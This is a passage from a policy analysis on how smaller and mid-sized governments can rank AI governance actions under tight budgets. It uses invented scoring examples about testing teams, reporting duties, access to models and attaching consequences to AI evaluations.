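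Those strengths include the international courts in The Hague, which could help the city become a centre for AI law, and a record of hosting talks on military AI. Heijmans and colleagues also mention their own institute's diplomatic academy, in which they have an interest. They recommend research on preventing risks in large language models, including how to keep meaningful human control. They warn that most of the policies they examined are too new to evaluate, so their study can give a ministry ideas but doesn't show that copying Singapore would work.

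All these agendas emphasize skills and partnerships, and they differ mostly according to what each country or region wants from AI. They list priorities, but a ministry with a fixed budget still has to decide what to leave out.

### A procedure for choosing

The ministry can begin by listing its assets: legal powers, specialists, languages, public purchasing, important industries and relations with other governments. It can then estimate each action's effect, using the test in the opening section, along with its cost and how much it depends on others. A testing team may need a developer's permission, and a proposed standard needs other countries' votes. Two officials should make the estimates separately and compare them. A large gap in their scores for a summit, such as 1 and 5, probably means they have different kinds of summit in mind.

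The ministry should estimate how much specialist time each action needs, as well as how much money, because a country with four AI specialists may run out of staff time first. It should also check which actions are worth more together than separately and which duplicate each other. It can then choose the best combination that its budget and staff allow, and vary the doubtful estimates to see whether the choice changes.

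The following example is invented. A ministry has a budget of 10 units and has scored five actions.

| Action | Cost | Value | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National testing team | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Reporting duty | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Standards delegation | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Joint testing | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Hosting a summit | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |

The testing team and the reporting duty add 3 more points if the ministry has both, because the testers can judge which reports are serious and use the reports to decide what to test for.

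A quick way to choose is to rank the actions by value per unit of cost and fund the highest-ranked first. This selects the duty, the standards delegation and joint testing, for a total value of 7.5. They cost 6 units, and the remaining 4 are not enough to fund either the team or the summit.

With five actions, the ministry can simply check every combination it can afford. Only five of them leave no room for another action.

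| Combination | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Team, duty, standards | 10 | 11.5, including the extra 3 |
| Duty, standards, joint testing | 6 | 7.5 |
| Team, joint testing | 10 | 7 |
| Summit, duty | 10 | 7 |
| Summit, standards | 9 | 5.5 |

The team, duty and standards delegation together score 11.5, far more than the set the ranking selected. The ranking missed this combination because it assessed each action separately and left money unspent. Without the extra 3 points, the combination would still score 8.5.

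This comparison rests on the doubtful assumption that the team will have models to test. Let *p* be the probability that developers give it access, and suppose that without access both the team's 4 points and the extra 3 are lost. The combination with the team is then worth 4.5 + 7*p*, while the cheaper one is worth 7.5. The team is the better choice only if *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. After the British experience of September 2026, a new institute should not assume its chances are that high.

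Two other assumptions can change this threshold substantially. A team without special access can still test released and open-weight models. If that testing preserved a quarter of the 7 points, the threshold would fall to about 24 percent. The combination that needs fewer units leaves 4 unused. If the ministry could get 2 points by using them on something else, the threshold would rise to 5/7, or about 71 percent.

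Before it hires a full team, the ministry should therefore ask developers what access they would give, for how long and on what terms. Meanwhile, it can begin the reporting duty and the standards delegation straight away, because the two best combinations include both and together they use only 3 units.

The scores are judgments, and so is their total. They are mainly useful for showing what a decision depends on. In this example, ministers would learn more from a developer's reply than from debating whether the team deserves a 4 or a 5.

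### A small state and a large market

The same scores can lead two countries to different choices. Imagine a state of three million people with its own language, a capable banking supervisor and four AI specialists. It has little to offer a developer, so its chance of access might be 20 percent. The combination with the team would then be worth 5.9, and the state should choose the cheaper combination. Now imagine a country like South Korea, with 50 million people and companies that make memory chips for AI processors. If its chance is 70 percent, the combination with the team is worth 9.4 and is clearly better.

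| | Small state | Large market with a chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Write and rehearse an emergency plan; ask banks and public bodies to report AI incidents; offer its language for a joint test; observe SC 42 | Write and rehearse an emergency plan; add a reporting duty to an existing law; negotiate access to models; hire the first testers |
| Second and third years | Turn the reporting request into a legal duty; test the AI that the government buys; agree on purchasing terms with neighbours | Expand the team; give a regulator power to act on its findings; set market conditions with partners; propose a testing standard |
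| Postpone | A summit; a general AI statute; a team for testing unreleased models | Threats to withhold chips; market conditions that no other country supports |

The small state starts with requests because its supervisor can issue them without waiting for parliament. The drafters will also learn from a year of reports which incidents the law should cover. The joint test comes before the state's own testing because it lets the specialists learn from experienced colleagues. Neighbours can then help with purchasing, because a single small contract gives a developer little reason to run extra tests.

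The country with the large market should negotiate access to models before it pays for a full testing team. In the example, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of getting access adds 0.7 points, so raising that chance from 40 to 70 percent would add 2.1 points, more than the whole standards delegation is worth. The country can raise the subject when an AI company asks to build a data centre, or when the US government wants its help with chip supplies. It should still hire a few testers at once, because the negotiators need to know which version of a model to ask for and how long a useful test takes.

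Conditions on the whole market come later for two reasons. The government needs experience with tests before it can demand sensible ones, and it needs partners so that it does not face American retaliation alone. Leicht advises early bargaining as part of a bottleneck strategy. That is a good argument for seeking access in the first year, but a weaker one for threatening to cut off chips, because a cutoff would hurt the country's own exporters.

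Both governments should review the order of their actions after a year. If nobody has filed an incident report, the small state should find out whether companies had no incidents or did not know where to report them. If a larger partner invites the small state's specialists to help test an unreleased model, the state's chance of access has risen and a bigger team may become worthwhile. If Washington blocks the large market's access, that country should move its testers to open-weight models and spend more on its fallback systems.

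### Consequences before prohibitions

In the three-year order, the large market gives a regulator the power to act on test results without waiting for an international ban on any AI capability. Schwab and colleagues argue for a similar sequence. They think that what middle powers can verify may be a more immediate question for them than what to prohibit, which has been the focus of international debate. In their view, the shortest step towards governance with real force is to attach consequences to evaluations that governments already carry out.

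In their data, sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one provision on evaluation, but only six of these provisions are in binding law, and two of the six only set up institutions. Of 31 public bodies created for AI, four have enforcement powers, and one of those four has only been proposed, in Kenya's bill. A government can change its own institute's mandate, or connect the institute to a regulator, without asking any other state. Doing so would also give it practical experience with thresholds, which governments have not yet agreed on.

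A government can attach a consequence to a test without waiting for a treaty to define an acceptable result. It still has to decide which result is bad enough, which is much of the work of drafting a prohibition, so the two tasks may be hard to separate. But it has to decide only for itself, and it can start with a narrow rule. For example, a health ministry could stop using any assistant that refuses fewer than 90 percent of dangerous requests in Swahili. The model in the invented Kenyan test refused only 80 percent, so the ministry would suspend it.

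Consequences could also make developers less willing to give testers access to unreleased models. This is a serious risk for Britain but much less so for a small state that tests only released models. A government can reduce the risk by applying consequences first to its own purchases and to firms it already supervises, and by using what it learns from voluntary early tests to get problems fixed before release.

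Poor tests are another danger. When a test result has legal consequences, a measurement error leads to a wrong decision, and the Network's members found that scores can depend heavily on the prompts. A bad result should therefore lead first to a second test by a different team, with the settings written down. The ministry can suspend the system if the second team confirms the result, or immediately if the possible harm is grave.

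The argument for putting consequences first is weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, one release anywhere may cause a disaster. Kenya's refusal to buy the model would not prevent that, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Only the developer or its home government can stop the release, so other countries need an agreement that includes that government. Postponing those negotiations until every country had repaired its domestic law would be a mistake.

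Schwab and colleagues also think that tighter definitions, including definitions of the capabilities that red lines would prohibit, would do more than any single new instrument to bring national rules closer together. This fits awkwardly with their first judgment about sequence, though the two are compatible if they apply to different tasks. A ministry can suspend an assistant under its own definition of failure, but two governments need a shared definition before one can rely on the other's test results.

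A government rarely has to choose between domestic measures and diplomacy, because different people do the work. A health ministry's lawyers can put a suspension clause into the next AI contract this year while the government's diplomats ask the countries that signed the September Call to agree on one threshold for AI help with biological weapons.
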